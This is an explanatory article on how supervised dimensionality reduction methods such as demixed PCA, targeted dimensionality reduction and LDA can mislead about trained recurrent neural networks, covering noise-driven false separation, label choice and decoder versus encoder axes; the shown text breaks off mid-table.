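# How supervised dimensionality reduction can mislead about trained recurrent neural networks

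## Recurrent networks, task conditions and what a projection can claim

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, which gives it a memory: its state at each step depends on both the current input and its previous state. Neuroscientists train RNNs on the same kinds of memory and decision tasks they give to monkeys and mice, and treat the trained networks as models of how a brain circuit might solve those tasks.

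Training a recurrent network to do a task does not explain how the network does it. To find out, researchers usually record the activity of every unit, reduce it to two or three numbers per time step, and plot the result. Many reduction methods are supervised, meaning that they use trial labels, such as the stimulus or the decision, to choose the plotted axes. The plots from supervised dimensionality reduction tend to be orderly and easy to read, but they can mislead researchers about the network in several ways.

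### The network and its task

The state of an RNN at step t is a list of N numbers, h(t), one for each unit. The network computes its next state as

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at that step, U holds the weights from the inputs to the units, W holds the N × N weights from the units to one another, and b is a constant for each unit. The function f acts on each unit separately; a common choice sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, known as a linear readout:

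z(t) = V h(t)

Training changes some or all of the numbers in W, U, V and b, which start at random values. The training algorithm repeatedly runs a batch of trials, measures how far z(t) is from the desired output, and adjusts each of these numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The desired output does not specify what h(t) should be during a trial. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, described this as defining "what" the network should do, with minimal constraints on "how". So any pattern in h(t) is either one that training happened to produce or one that was there at the start.

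Their task has become a standard example. A monkey sees a cloud of moving coloured dots, and a cue tells it to judge either their direction of motion or their colour. It then looks at one of two targets to report its choice. The network version replaces the dots with noisy input signals for motion and colour, and the cue with another input. The task is interesting because the same dots can require opposite choices. If the motion indicates the right target and the colour indicates the left, the correct choice is right under the motion cue and left under the colour cue, so the network has to ignore a signal it still receives.

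In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained a network of 50 units on a version of the task in which each trial lasts 3,000 milliseconds, in steps of 40. The cue is on from 320 to 1,000 milliseconds. The network must remember it through a 200-millisecond gap, after which the evidence arrives and stays on until the end of the trial. Motion and colour each have two input streams, one for left and one for right. The strength of the evidence, called its coherence, is between −0.2 and 0.2. At a motion coherence of 0.2, the rightward stream carries 0.6 and the leftward stream 0.4; at 0.04, they carry 0.52 and 0.48. The noise on each stream has a standard deviation of about 0.03 per step, so on the hardest trials a single step favours the correct side only about four times in five, and the network does better by adding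 up evidence over time. Two outputs represent the two choices, and the larger one at the end of the trial counts as the answer.

Their update rule is a leaky variant of the one above, in which a unit keeps 80 per cent of its old activity at each step and takes the other 20 per cent from the new input. The training objective also penalises large activity, which limits the total without imposing a particular pattern.

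### From activity to a table, and from a table to a plot

A condition is one combination of task variables. With six motion coherences, six colour coherences and two cues, the task has 72 conditions. Running the trained network many times in each condition and averaging over the repeats gives a three-dimensional array of 50 units by 72 conditions by 75 time steps. Laying the conditions end to end turns this array into a table, X, with 50 rows and 72 × 75 = 5,400 columns. Each row holds one unit's average activity across all conditions and time steps, and each column holds the average activity of all 50 units at one time step in one condition.

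*Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes applying the same flattening to single trials without averaging, which gives a longer and noisier table.

A column of 50 numbers is also a point in a space with 50 axes, one per unit. The point moves during a trial, and its path is called a trajectory. We can't visualize a path in 50 dimensions, so the next step is to find a few informative directions to project it onto. The usual first choice is principal component analysis (PCA).

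1. Subtract from each row of X its own mean, so that the cloud of points sits around zero.
2. Take a direction, meaning a list d of 50 weights whose squares add up to one. The product dX gives a single number for every condition and time step. This is the projected activity along d.
3. Choose the d for which those 5,400 numbers have the largest variance. That is the first principal component.
4. Look for the direction of largest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

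In matrix terms the directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XXᵀ/5,400, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. An equivalent definition will be useful later. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, write PCA as the search for a matrix D, with the chosen directions as its rows, that minimises

‖X − DᵀDX‖²

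DX compresses the table to a few rows, and Dᵀ expands it back to 50. Because the directions are at right angles, any variance the projection loses becomes reconstruction error, so maximizing the variance kept also minimizes the error. The formula contains no task labels, so shuffling the condition names across the columns of X would not change the axes PCA returns.

To draw the plot, the researcher takes the first two or three rows of DX and connects the 75 points for each condition. Where curves separate, the states in that table differ along the plotted axes, but states whose curves overlap may still be far apart in the 47 or 48 dimensions that the plot leaves out.

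### Why researchers turn to labels

PCA often compresses activity well. In Langdon and Engel's network, the first eight components held 97.9 per cent of the variance. But the components are hard to interpret, because most units in such networks respond to a mixture of motion, colour, context and choice (mixed selectivity), and PCA is not designed to separate these variables. Kobak and colleagues analysed 832 neurons from monkey prefrontal cortex, recorded in 12 conditions of a task that required comparing two vibrations. The first six components captured 69 per cent of the variance, but several of them carried both stimulus and decision, and strong changes over time dominated the components. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, report the same pattern more widely: the leading components often follow the progress of the trial, which is common to all conditions,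 and the variables the experimenter cares about appear in later components.

A principal component that explains little of the variance in a network's activity can still be important to the task. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained RNN-based agents to stop at a reward zone on a virtual track. On some trials there was no visible cue, and the agents had to find the zone by adding up a speed signal. The sixth principal component of one agent's activity explained 4.1 per cent of the variance and would be left out of a plot of the first three components, but holding it fixed cut performance on the uncued trials by 93 per cent.

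The obvious remedy is to use labels to tell the method what to look for. Mante and colleagues first used PCA to reduce their prefrontal recordings to 12 dimensions, then used the trial labels to find one axis each for choice, motion, colour and context. Kobak and colleagues propose demixed PCA, which also uses labels but tries to preserve more of the original activity. Labelled axes make plots much easier to read, but readers may accept a name like "motion" too readily, since it comes from the researcher's labels.

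### Three claims in one plot

Take the trials of the running example in which the cue says "colour", and project the network's activity onto a motion axis. Suppose that the curves fan out neatly in order of motion coherence, although motion is the thing to be ignored. Someone looking at this plot could come away believing any of the following:

- In these trials, the network's activity differed along this axis according to motion.
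- The difference would show up again in fresh trials, and it is there because of training.
- The network uses the difference, in the sense that its choices depend on it.

The plot is evidence only that the conditions separate in these trials. That separation is less informative than it looks when the axis was chosen to separate the conditions, because with enough units and few enough trials, a method fitted to find separation will find some in pure noise. Separation that comes from fitting the axes to a finite sample and vanishes on new data is a sampling artefact.

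To show that the difference is repeatable, one has to fit the axes on one set of trials and project a different set onto them. Mante and colleagues did something close to this with their monkey data. They split the trials at random into two sets and estimated axes and trajectories separately in each. The trajectories from one set explained on average 94 per cent of the variance in the other, which is good evidence against a sampling artefact.

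A reliable difference between leftward and rightward motion is no evidence about learning. The motion signal also enters a network with random weights through U, so that network's states will probably differ reliably between the two directions on fresh trials too. Inherited structure is any difference between conditions that the inputs, the architecture or smoothness in time produce without learning. It can be detected by comparing the trained network with something that lacks the training, most simply the same network before training. Hawes and Nolan followed their agents' principal components through training and found both learned and inherited structure. A loop that corresponded to location on the track developed as the agent learned, while information about speed, which was one of the inputs, was present throughout. They could not have distinguished the two from a plot of the trained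 network alone.

A network may not use a difference that is present in its activity, and Langdon and Engel provide the clearest example. They fitted a linear decoder that predicted motion coherence from the activity of their 50 units. It performed almost as well on new trials (r² = 0.531) as on those used for fitting (r² = 0.535). Along the decoder's axis, motion appeared as strongly when the cue said "colour" as when it said "motion", which suggests that the network lets irrelevant evidence in and deals with it later. But when they pushed the activity along that axis while the network was running, its choices barely changed. A push of the same size along a different motion axis, taken from a model that also had to account for the network's behaviour, shifted the choices as expected. Along this second axis, the irrelevant motion signal was suppressed. The decoder had found unused structure,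 meaning condition differences that are present in the activity but do not affect the output. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activity or the weights, showed that this structure was unused.

Whether training produced a pattern and whether the network uses it are separate questions, so these claims do not each imply the ones before them. In reservoir computing, which Bayones and colleagues describe as a complementary way of modelling circuits, researchers typically leave the random recurrent weights fixed and train only the readout. The output then depends entirely on h(t), the activity shaped by those untrained weights. A network can therefore rely on inherited patterns, and evidence that a pattern grew during training would not establish that the network needs it.

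*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) draws a related distinction for brain recordings. Under the weak principle, reducing dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of complicated data, while under the strong principle it reveals how the circuit computes. The same plot is compatible with either principle, and much of the trouble with supervised projections comes from making a plot for convenience and then captioning it as if it showed how the network computes.

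### Why trained networks are a good place to test this

Evidence for use is hard to get in an animal. Mante and colleagues pooled 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit recordings from two monkeys, most of them made in separate sessions, and could not observe the connections between the cells or the signals arriving from elsewhere. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later fitted models to prefrontal activity from monkeys selecting between sensory inputs by context. Two mechanisms fitted equally well, so the recordings could not show whether the context cue changed the recurrent dynamics or subtly changed the inputs.

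For an RNN, the researcher can answer that question immediately because they supply the inputs. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) calls such networks "fully observable" because every unit's activity and every weight can be read. A researcher can also generate unlimited new trials, go back to the untrained network, train many copies from different random starts (Langdon and Engel trained 200), and set the state to any value at any step to see what follows.

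We can also see the readout. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) point out in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* that a linear readout is itself a projection, so we can tell from V exactly which directions of h(t) affect the output at step t. Suppose we add a small change δ to h(t), chosen so that Vδ = 0. The output z(t) stays the same, but the input to f at the next step changes by Wδ, and part of the resulting change in h(t+1) may lie along directions that affect the output. A direction that has no effect on the current output can therefore decide the answer ten steps later, so comparing a plotted axis with the readout weights cannot settle whether the network uses that axis.

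Full access to a trained network also lets researchers check the projection method against a known answer. Mante and colleagues used regression to estimate a motion direction from their trained network's activity, as they had done for the monkeys, and compared it with the weights through which the motion signal entered the network. The two nearly coincided on trials where motion was irrelevant, but where motion was relevant, the estimated direction leaned heavily towards the choice axis because the network was adding up motion evidence along that axis. The motion axis in their monkey plots is only the part of the estimated direction at right angles to the choice axis. Without that step, the motion axis would partly reflect choice.

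## How demixed PCA and its relatives choose their axes

Mante and colleagues estimated their motion axis first and then separated it from the choice axis. Demixed PCA (dPCA) makes this kind of separation part of the fit. It splits the activity table into one piece per task variable, then finds the axes that best reconstruct each piece from the full activity.

### Splitting the activity table

The piece that belongs to one variable is its marginalisation, and computing it takes nothing more than averages. Take a single unit at a single time step, in a task with two stimuli and two decisions. Suppose its average activity is:

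| | Left decision | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulus A | 1 | 3 |
| Stimulus B | 5 | 11 |

The mean of the four numbers is 5. Averaging over decisions gives 2 for stimulus A and 8 for stimulus B, so the stimulus part is −3 or +3. Averaging over stimuli gives 3 for left and 7 for right, so the decision part is −2 or +2. Adding these parts to the mean predicts 0, 4, 6 and 10. The leftovers (+1, −1, −1, +1) are the interaction, which depends on the pairing of stimulus and decision.

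Kobak and colleagues apply this arithmetic to every unit at every time step. The average over all conditions at a time step, minus the unit's overall mean, forms a condition-independent part, which follows the progress of the trial. The full table is then

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise

where the noise is the deviation of single trials from their condition's average. Each piece is a table of the same size as X, with the averages repeated wherever they apply.

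If every condition has the same number of trials, these pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of X. This no longer holds when the numbers are unequal. In a toy example from Kobak and colleagues, the activity of two units was uncorrelated when all four conditions had the same number of trials, but had a correlation of 0.8 when two of the conditions had ten times as many trials as the others. They address this by working from condition averages, so that a rare condition counts as much as a common one. Someone studying an RNN can run the same number of trials for each input, but can't set the number for each decision, because the network makes the decisions.

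### Fitting the axes

Write X_φ for the marginalisation of a variable φ, such as the stimulus. For each φ, dPCA minimises

‖X_φ − F D X‖² + μ‖F D‖²

As in PCA, D compresses the activity and a second matrix, F, expands it again. But the target is X_φ instead of X, and F need not be the transpose of D. The rows of D are the decoder axes and the columns of F are the encoder axes.

Because the pieces of X are uncorrelated, the first term splits in two:

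‖X_φ − F D X_φ‖² + ‖F D (X − X_φ)‖²

The first is the part of φ that the reconstruction misses. The second is everything else that enters the reconstruction, including the other task variables, time and noise. A good decoder therefore has to capture one variable and cancel the rest.

The term μ‖F D‖² is a ridge penalty, which discourages the large weights often needed to exploit tiny differences between units. Kobak and colleagues chose its strength by cross-validation, holding out one trial per neuron in each condition and keeping the value that gave the smallest error. In their four data sets the penalty made almost no difference. They attribute this to having recorded most neurons in separate sessions, which forced them to treat the noise in each neuron as independent. They warn that the result may not hold for simultaneous recordings. Recordings of an RNN's units are always simultaneous,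 so the penalty could matter more there.

No iterative search is necessary. The solution takes three steps:

1. Ignore the limit on the number of axes and solve the least-squares problem. The answer is A = X_φXᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹, an N × N matrix that turns the full activity into the best estimate of X_φ.
2. Compute the fitted values AX and run PCA on them. Call the leading directions U.
3. Set F = U and D = UᵀA.

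Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression, and Bayones and colleagues still describe dPCA that way in 2026. The researcher repeats the procedure for each marginalisation X_φ and plots DX, the projection of the full activity, rather than DX_φ. The motion marginalisation contains no colour signal by construction, so its projection could never show any. Projecting the full activity can show colour on the motion axes if the demixing has failed.

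### Why each component has two axes

The difference between decoder and encoder is easiest to see with two units. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use an example in which the first channel contains a signal s plus noise n, and the second contains only the same noise:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

Let the signal have variance 1 and the noise variance v, with no correlation between them. The marginalisation for s has s in its first row and zeros in its second. Without a ridge penalty, the first step of dPCA gives

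A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] × [[1 + v, v], [v, v]]⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 0]]

The noise variance cancels out. The fitted values AX are s in the first row and zeros in the second, so PCA can find only the direction (1, 0). This direction is the encoder, and the decoder is (1, 0)A = (1, −1).

The projection x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. It gives unit 2 as much weight as unit 1, although unit 2 carries no signal and serves only to subtract the noise. Someone who read the decoder weights as a list of the units that carry the signal would wrongly include unit 2. The encoder weights correctly indicate which units carry the signal.

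An uninformative unit can even get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel correlated with the class label at 0.83 and the other at 0.04. The best linear classifier gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and its output correlated with the label at 0.92. Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the pattern for any linear decoder. For a single component, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each unit and the projected activity. In the earlier two-unit example, those covariances are 1 and 0.

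A ridge penalty μ changes the decoder but not the encoder here. The decoder becomes proportional to (v + m, −v), where m is μ divided by the number of columns in X. As μ grows, the decoder turns towards the encoder, and some of the noise returns to the projection.

### What related methods optimise

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the classic method for separating labelled groups, picks the direction along which the variance between group averages is largest relative to the variance within groups. Kobak and colleagues show that LDA is the same kind of regression as dPCA, except that it reconstructs a table of zeros and ones recording which group each data point belongs to, instead of the groups' average activity. LDA's target therefore doesn't include the size of the difference in activity between groups.

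Suppose we record two uncorrelated units. In the first, motion contributes a variance of 4 and everything else contributes another 4. In the second, motion contributes 0.01 and everything else 0.0001. LDA ranks the second unit higher because its ratio of motion variance to other variance is 100 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for the first. dPCA ranks the first unit far higher because its fitted values have a variance of 2, compared with about 0.01 for the second. LDA is therefore more likely to return a difference that is clean but tiny. This may matter less in practice. When Kobak and colleagues extended LDA to several variables and ran it on their four data sets, the components were very similar to those from dPCA. They suggest that the data may have been unusually convenient, with evenly spaced stimulus responses and only two possible decisions.

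Targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR), the method of Mante and colleagues, runs the regression in the opposite direction:

1. Use PCA to find the leading directions of the condition averages.
2. For each unit and time step, regress activity on the task variables.
3. For each variable, collect the regression coefficients of all units into a vector, and project it onto the leading PCA directions.
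4. Keep the vector from the time step at which it is longest.
5. Make the vectors for the different variables orthogonal, one after another.

The regression coefficients describe how each variable appears in the units, so they resemble encoder axes, but TDR uses them to read the variable out. If n in the two-unit example is now the decision, a second task variable, the coefficients are (1, 0) for the stimulus and (1, 1) for the decision. When the stimulus goes first in the last step, its axis stays at (1, 0) and the projection is s + n, which mixes the two variables. The decision axis becomes (0, 1), which gives n alone. When the decision goes first, the stimulus axis becomes (1, −1), which gives s alone, but the decision axis gives s + 2n. Kobak and colleagues picked whichever order worked best for each data set, and TDR still demixed less well than dPCA.

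Users of dPCA can reintroduce this problem by orthogonalizing the components afterwards. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), a study of brain recordings from a maze task, orthogonalizes three dPCA components for position and goal, removing the goal component from the position components. In the two-unit example, dPCA's decoders are (1, −1) for the stimulus and (0, 1) for the decision. Removing the stimulus decoder from the decision decoder leaves (½, ½), which mixes the stimulus back into the decision readout.

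TDR also assumes a shape for each unit's response. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* uses a refinement of TDR that codes the benefit on offer as 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 and fits one coefficient to it, so the model's response to benefit alone is twice as large at 8 as at 4. A unit that responded most to middling offers could easily get a coefficient near zero. dPCA would include that unit because it works from averages, but its labels are less specific. A "motion" component, for example, might follow the strength of the motion regardless of its direction.

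A more direct approach maximises the correlation between the projected activity and the task variable itself. *Message-Relevant Dimension Reduction of Neural Populations* (Merkley, Grover and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that does this one axis at a time. On the two units, it would find the same (1, −1) axis as dPCA. On recordings from two brain areas of a mouse detecting whisker movements, most of the alternative methods failed to detect that one of the areas depended on the stimulus. Only dPCA led to the same conclusion as the new method about how the stimulus reached the two areas, and with less confidence. This was a pilot with a single animal, but it shows that the choice of objective can change a scientific conclusion.

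### The case for dPCA

The main attraction of dPCA is that it separates variables without discarding much of the activity. On the 832 prefrontal neurons from the vibration task, TDR's two components explained 22 per cent of the variance. This is partly because there were only two, but TDR has no standard way of producing more. With dPCA, Kobak and colleagues could extract as many components as they liked, and these explained almost as much variance in total as the same number of principal components, which explain the most possible.

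The demixing index measures this separation. It is the largest share of variance that comes from any one marginalisation when the condition averages are projected onto a decoder axis. A component whose variance is 80 per cent stimulus, 10 per cent time, 5 per cent decision and 5 per cent interaction scores 0.8. With four marginalisations, the index runs from 0.25 to 1. In the vibration data, single neurons averaged 0.55, the first 15 principal components 0.76, and the first 15 dPCA components 0.98. An earlier version of dPCA, which forced all the axes to be orthogonal, scored 0.95.

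This is a real improvement, but the index has limitations. It ignores size, so a component with a thousandth of the variance can score 1. In the published plots, a small component can look as tall as a large one because the vertical scale differs from row to row. A component that only follows time can also score 1, and condition-independent activity made up 65 to 90 per cent of the signal variance in the four data sets. Finally, Kobak and colleagues computed the index on the same averages that they had used to fit the axes, so a high score shows that the fit succeeded on those data, but not that the axes would demix new trials.

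They report needing about 100 neurons for satisfactory demixing, and expect to need more with more than three task variables, because the number of interactions grows exponentially. Some activity cannot be demixed at all. For example, if x₁ = s + n and x₂ = 2(s + n), no weighting of the two units separates s from n. An earlier version of the work, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014), describes successful demixing as a non-trivial fact about the brain data. Whether it is non-trivial depends on the amount of data, because a linear decoder can demix arbitrary activity exactly if there are enough units and few enough data points.

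### What the labels decide

The method also needs discrete variables and data from every combination of their values. In one experiment, rats had to classify mixtures of two odours and made essentially no mistakes on the pure odours. With no error trials for the pure odours, Kobak and colleagues had to leave them out of the fit. They suggest filling such gaps with a simple model of each neuron's response, but that brings back the kind of assumption that dPCA was meant to avoid.

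A subtler problem is that the choice of labels determines what a component is called. In another data set that Kobak and colleagues analysed, monkeys saw two squares, separated by a delay, in either the same place or opposite places, and had to report whether the locations matched. The labels were the location of the first square and the match decision, and dPCA found strong interaction components. Kobak and colleagues recognised these as "stimulus components in disguise" because they encoded the location of the second square.

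The reason is easiest to see with only two locations, coded −1 and +1, and with a match coded as +1 and a non-match as −1. The second location is then the first location multiplied by the match code. If a unit responds only to the second location, its activity averaged over match and non-match trials is the same for both first locations, and its activity averaged over first locations is the same for match and non-match trials. All of its variance therefore goes to the interaction between first location and match. If the researcher had used the two locations as labels instead, the same unit would have been a pure stimulus unit, and the match decision would have become the interaction.

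Something similar would happen in the running example of motion, colour and context. Suppose the network always answers correctly and a unit carries only the final choice. With motion, colour and context as labels, that unit's variance splits equally among motion, colour, the interaction of motion with context, and the interaction of colour with context, and none of it is labelled as choice. Adding choice as a fourth label would not work, because a network that never errs provides no trials in which it chose left when the relevant evidence pointed right.

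### Three uses on trained networks

Wan, Menendez and Postle (2022), in *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, trained RNNs on a 2-back task. The network sees a sequence drawn from six stimuli and reports whether each one matches the stimulus two places earlier. An item is unprioritised just after it appears, because the network has to remember it but the next comparison uses the item before it. One stimulus later, it becomes prioritised. The RNNs were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have gates that control what the network keeps. The researchers analysed ten networks with 7 units and ten with 60, all at least 99.5 per cent accurate.

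Wan and colleagues averaged the activity for each of the six stimuli at one time step while the item was unprioritised, and fitted two axes to those averages. They did the same at one time step while the item was prioritised, meaning that the network was about to need it. In the 7-unit networks, the two axes explained 97.4 per cent of the stimulus variance in the unprioritised case and 99.8 per cent in the prioritised case. They projected the averages from other time steps onto the same axes. The order of the stimuli along the first axis reversed between the two states. They concluded that the network keeps both items active but in different formats, which could stop the unprioritised item from interfering with the current comparison.

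The reversal is fairly convincing as a description, because the researchers fitted each pair of axes at one time step and the order at the others could have come out differently. The variance figures are less impressive than they look. Six averages can span at most five dimensions around their mean, so the best two axes will capture a sizeable share of the variance in any data. With only one time step, the target and the input in their version of the dPCA loss are the same six points, so the method reduces to ordinary PCA of the stimulus averages. There is nothing left to demix, because averaging has already removed the other remembered item and the decision. The projections are compatible with the idea that the reversal prevents interference, but they don't test it.

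The second use concerns a task in which a monkey sees a checkerboard of red and green squares and reaches for whichever of two targets matches the dominant colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the colour decision alone does not determine the reach direction. In *A mechanistic multi-area recurrent network model of decision-making*, Kleinman, Chandrasekaran and Kao (2021) trained networks on this task with three areas of 100 units, connected in a chain. They ran dPCA separately on each area's activity from the whole trial and took one axis each for colour, target configuration and direction.

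They then compared the colour and direction axes with the connections between areas. For each set of connections, they identified the activity patterns that those connections transmit most strongly and measured how much each axis overlapped with these patterns. The direction axis overlapped more than the colour axis, however many patterns they included. They concluded that the network passes on the direction of the reach and filters out the colour. A later paper from the same project, *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, compares such networks with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex. The prefrontal area carried colour, configuration and direction, while the premotor area carried mostly direction.

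Kleinman and colleagues rightly used the encoder axes for this comparison, because the next area receives the connection weights multiplied by the activity pattern, and the encoder describes that pattern. A decoder axis could put most of its weight on units that only cancel noise. But their choice of labels needs the same scrutiny as in the two-squares task, because any two of colour choice, target configuration and direction determine the third. If they had labelled only colour and configuration, direction would have been an interaction between them.

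A more recent study, *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), uses dPCA to decide which of two networks is more like a brain. The researchers trained two types of artificial agent, one with a recurrent layer and one purely feedforward, to find a reward in a T-shaped maze under two rules. The reward was always on the same side relative to the agent's starting position under one rule, and always in the same place in the room under the other. The researchers ran dPCA on a later layer of each agent and on 612 neurons from the rat hippocampus, with components for the rule, time, and whether the trial was correct.

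Interaction components explained 13 per cent of the variance in the recurrent agent, 17 per cent in the rats and 37 per cent in the feedforward agent. The recurrent agent's rule components also matched the rats' more closely than the feedforward agent's did. Pedamonti and colleagues took these results as support for the idea that recurrence is important in the hippocampus. They also cited behavioural evidence that only the recurrent agent could learn both rules when it saw just part of the maze.

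One weakness of the comparison of interaction shares is that the agents have no data for one of the four combinations of rule and outcome. They never made an error under the first rule, even though the researchers took their activity from an intermediate stage of learning to make their performance more like the rats'. Three averages are not enough to separate the effects of rule, outcome and their interaction, so the agents' interaction shares depend partly on how the analysis treats the missing combination.

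## How maximising differences creates separation from noise

Demixed PCA (dPCA) and related methods look for axes along which condition averages differ. Averages over a finite number of noisy trials always differ slightly, even when the underlying activity is the same, and a method that can combine hundreds of units can add these differences up into a large gap. Noise-free networks have a related problem that more trials cannot fix. With enough units, dPCA can split almost any activity into clean "stimulus" and "decision" components.

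### Three identical groups

The clearest demonstrations come from biologists who compare the shapes of bones. They often have far more measurements than specimens, and some of them use between-group PCA, which works as follows:

1. Average each measurement over the specimens in each group.
2. Run PCA on the group averages alone. With g groups, this gives at most g − 1 axes.
3. Project every specimen onto those axes and plot the result.

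If we replace specimens with trials and measurements with units, this is close to what dPCA does for a single task variable.

Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, simulated three groups of ten specimens, with 300 measurements per specimen. Every measurement was an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the groups differed only by chance. The between-groups PCA plot still showed three separate clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. Twelve repeats gave the same picture, except that the triangle pointed in a different direction each time.

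We can work out how large the gaps should be. The average of n independent measurements with variance 1 has variance 1/n. The spread of g such averages around their own centre is a little smaller, (1/n)(g − 1)/g, because the centre comes from the same averages. Adding this up over p measurements gives a total variance of

(p/n) × (g − 1)/g

For p = 300, n = 10 and g = 3, this is 20, and the two plotted axes capture all of it. In Bookstein's first simulation, the variances along the two axes were 11.28 and 10.07, close to the predicted 10 each.

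Within a group, the variance along either axis is only about 1. This is because the axes depend only on the group averages, which in this kind of random data are independent of how individual specimens scatter around them. The axes are therefore random directions relative to that scatter. Each group average lies about √20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations from the centre of the plot, and any two averages are about 7.7 standard deviations apart. Doubling the number of measurements would double the variance between groups and leave the variance within them at about 1.

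Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain that the same effect arises because the g − 1 axes keep all the variation between the group averages but only a small part of the variation within groups. For independent measurements, they estimate that differences between groups make up p/(p + g(n − 1)) of the plotted variance. In the simulation above, this is 92 per cent, although group membership accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance in the full 300 dimensions.

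Their own sampling experiments used 120 specimens in three identical groups of 40, with 12, 120 or 360 measurements. By their formula, the between-group share of the plotted variance is 9, 51 and 75 per cent respectively, and the groups in the plots moved apart as expected. Overlap, the proportion of specimens closer to another group's average than to their own, decreased with more measurements and increased with larger groups.

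Small groups are especially likely to look distinctive. For a group of n with p measurements each, the squared distance of the group's average from the true centre is about p/n. With 300 measurements, that is 30 for a group of ten and 7.5 for a group of 40. Bookstein found that between-group PCA therefore tends to put the smallest group at the end of an axis. In a trained network, the small group is the error trials. If a network gets 950 of 1,000 trials right, the average for its errors has 19 times the noise variance of the average for its correct trials. dPCA weights rare and common conditions equally, so much of that noise can end up in the decision or interaction component.

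*An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models* (2022) reproduced these results with 300 uncorrelated variables and with simulated faces. Weighting the groups by size corrected the distorted variances but did not remove the false differences. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests having at least as many samples in every group as there are variables. By the formula above, the false variance along each axis would then be at most 1/g of the variance within groups, so three identical groups would overlap heavily.

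### How much of this carries over to dPCA

Suppose we run dPCA on the 30 simulated specimens, with group as the only label and no ridge penalty. Thirty points span at most 29 dimensions around their mean. With 300 measurements per specimen, dPCA therefore has enough dimensions to map every specimen exactly to its group's average, and each cluster shrinks to a single point. This is worse than between-group PCA, which leaves the scatter within groups at its normal size.

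A ridge penalty does not solve the problem. As the penalty μ grows, the matrix A from the dPCA solution approaches X_φX_φᵀ/μ, which depends only on the group averages, and the plotted plane becomes the one that between-group PCA chooses. The false separation therefore survives whether the penalty is very small or very large. A large penalty shrinks the projected values towards zero, but this is easy to miss if the plot rescales its axes.

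LDA has the same weakness, because it favours directions in which the scatter within groups happens to be small. In *Why Clusters and Other Patterns Can Seem to be Found in Analyses*, Rohlf (2020) applied the multi-group version of LDA to random data with only 15 variables and eight specimens per group. This produced false clusters that were more distinct than those from between-group PCA on the same data.

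dPCA does have an advantage when there are many more trials than units. Its objective penalises trial-to-trial noise that reaches the reconstruction, and with enough trials no weighting of the units can cancel the noise in all of them at once. But dPCA plots usually show only condition averages. In a between-group PCA plot, the reader can compare the distance between clusters with their width. A plot of averages has no width to compare with, so a gap much smaller than the noise on a single trial can fill the whole panel.

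### Exact demixing in a noise-free network

Researchers often analyse trained RNNs with the noise switched off. The same input then produces exactly the same activity every time, so a single run per condition gives its average. This removes something that dPCA relies on. When Kobak and colleagues fit dPCA to condition averages, the first step is

A = X_φXᵀ(XXᵀ + mC + μI)⁻¹

Here X is the table of averages, m is its number of columns (conditions times time steps), and C is the covariance of the trial-to-trial noise. The noise and the ridge penalty enter the formula in the same place, and both discourage decoders that depend on delicate cancellations between units. Without noise, C is zero, and if μ is also zero or tiny, nothing discourages such decoders.

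With enough units, dPCA then demixes the activity perfectly:

1. Subtract each unit's mean, so that every row of X is a list of m numbers that add up to zero. The set of all such lists has m − 1 dimensions.
2. Suppose that X has rank m − 1, meaning that m − 1 of its rows are independent of one another. This takes at least m − 1 units. Weighted sums of the rows can then produce every list of m numbers that adds up to zero.
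3. Each row of a marginalisation X_φ also adds up to zero. So there is a matrix A for which AX = X_φ exactly, and least squares will find one, because no fit has an error below zero. (With more than m − 1 units, XXᵀ has no inverse, and a pseudo-inverse picks the solution with the smallest weights.)
4. dPCA sets D = UᵀA, where the columns of U are the principal directions of AX. The projection of the full activity is therefore DX = UᵀAX = UᵀX_φ.

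The last line shows that projecting the full activity gives the same curves as projecting the marginalisation alone. Plotting DX is normally a useful check, because other variables appear in the plot if the demixing has failed. Here they cannot appear, so every component gets a perfect demixing index of 1.

This argument depends only on the rank of X, so it works for a trained network, an untrained one or a table of random numbers. We could also shuffle the condition names and get a different set of perfectly demixed components.

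Take a task with 4 stimuli, 2 decisions and 20 time steps, and a network of 256 units. There are 4 × 2 × 20 = 160 points, so 159 independent units would be enough. Now replace the activity with independent random numbers. Kobak and colleagues point out that noise divides among the marginalisations in proportion to their degrees of freedom, meaning the number of values in each that can vary independently. With S stimuli, Q decisions and T time steps, we get:

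| Marginalisation | Degrees of freedom | Value here | Share of pure noise |
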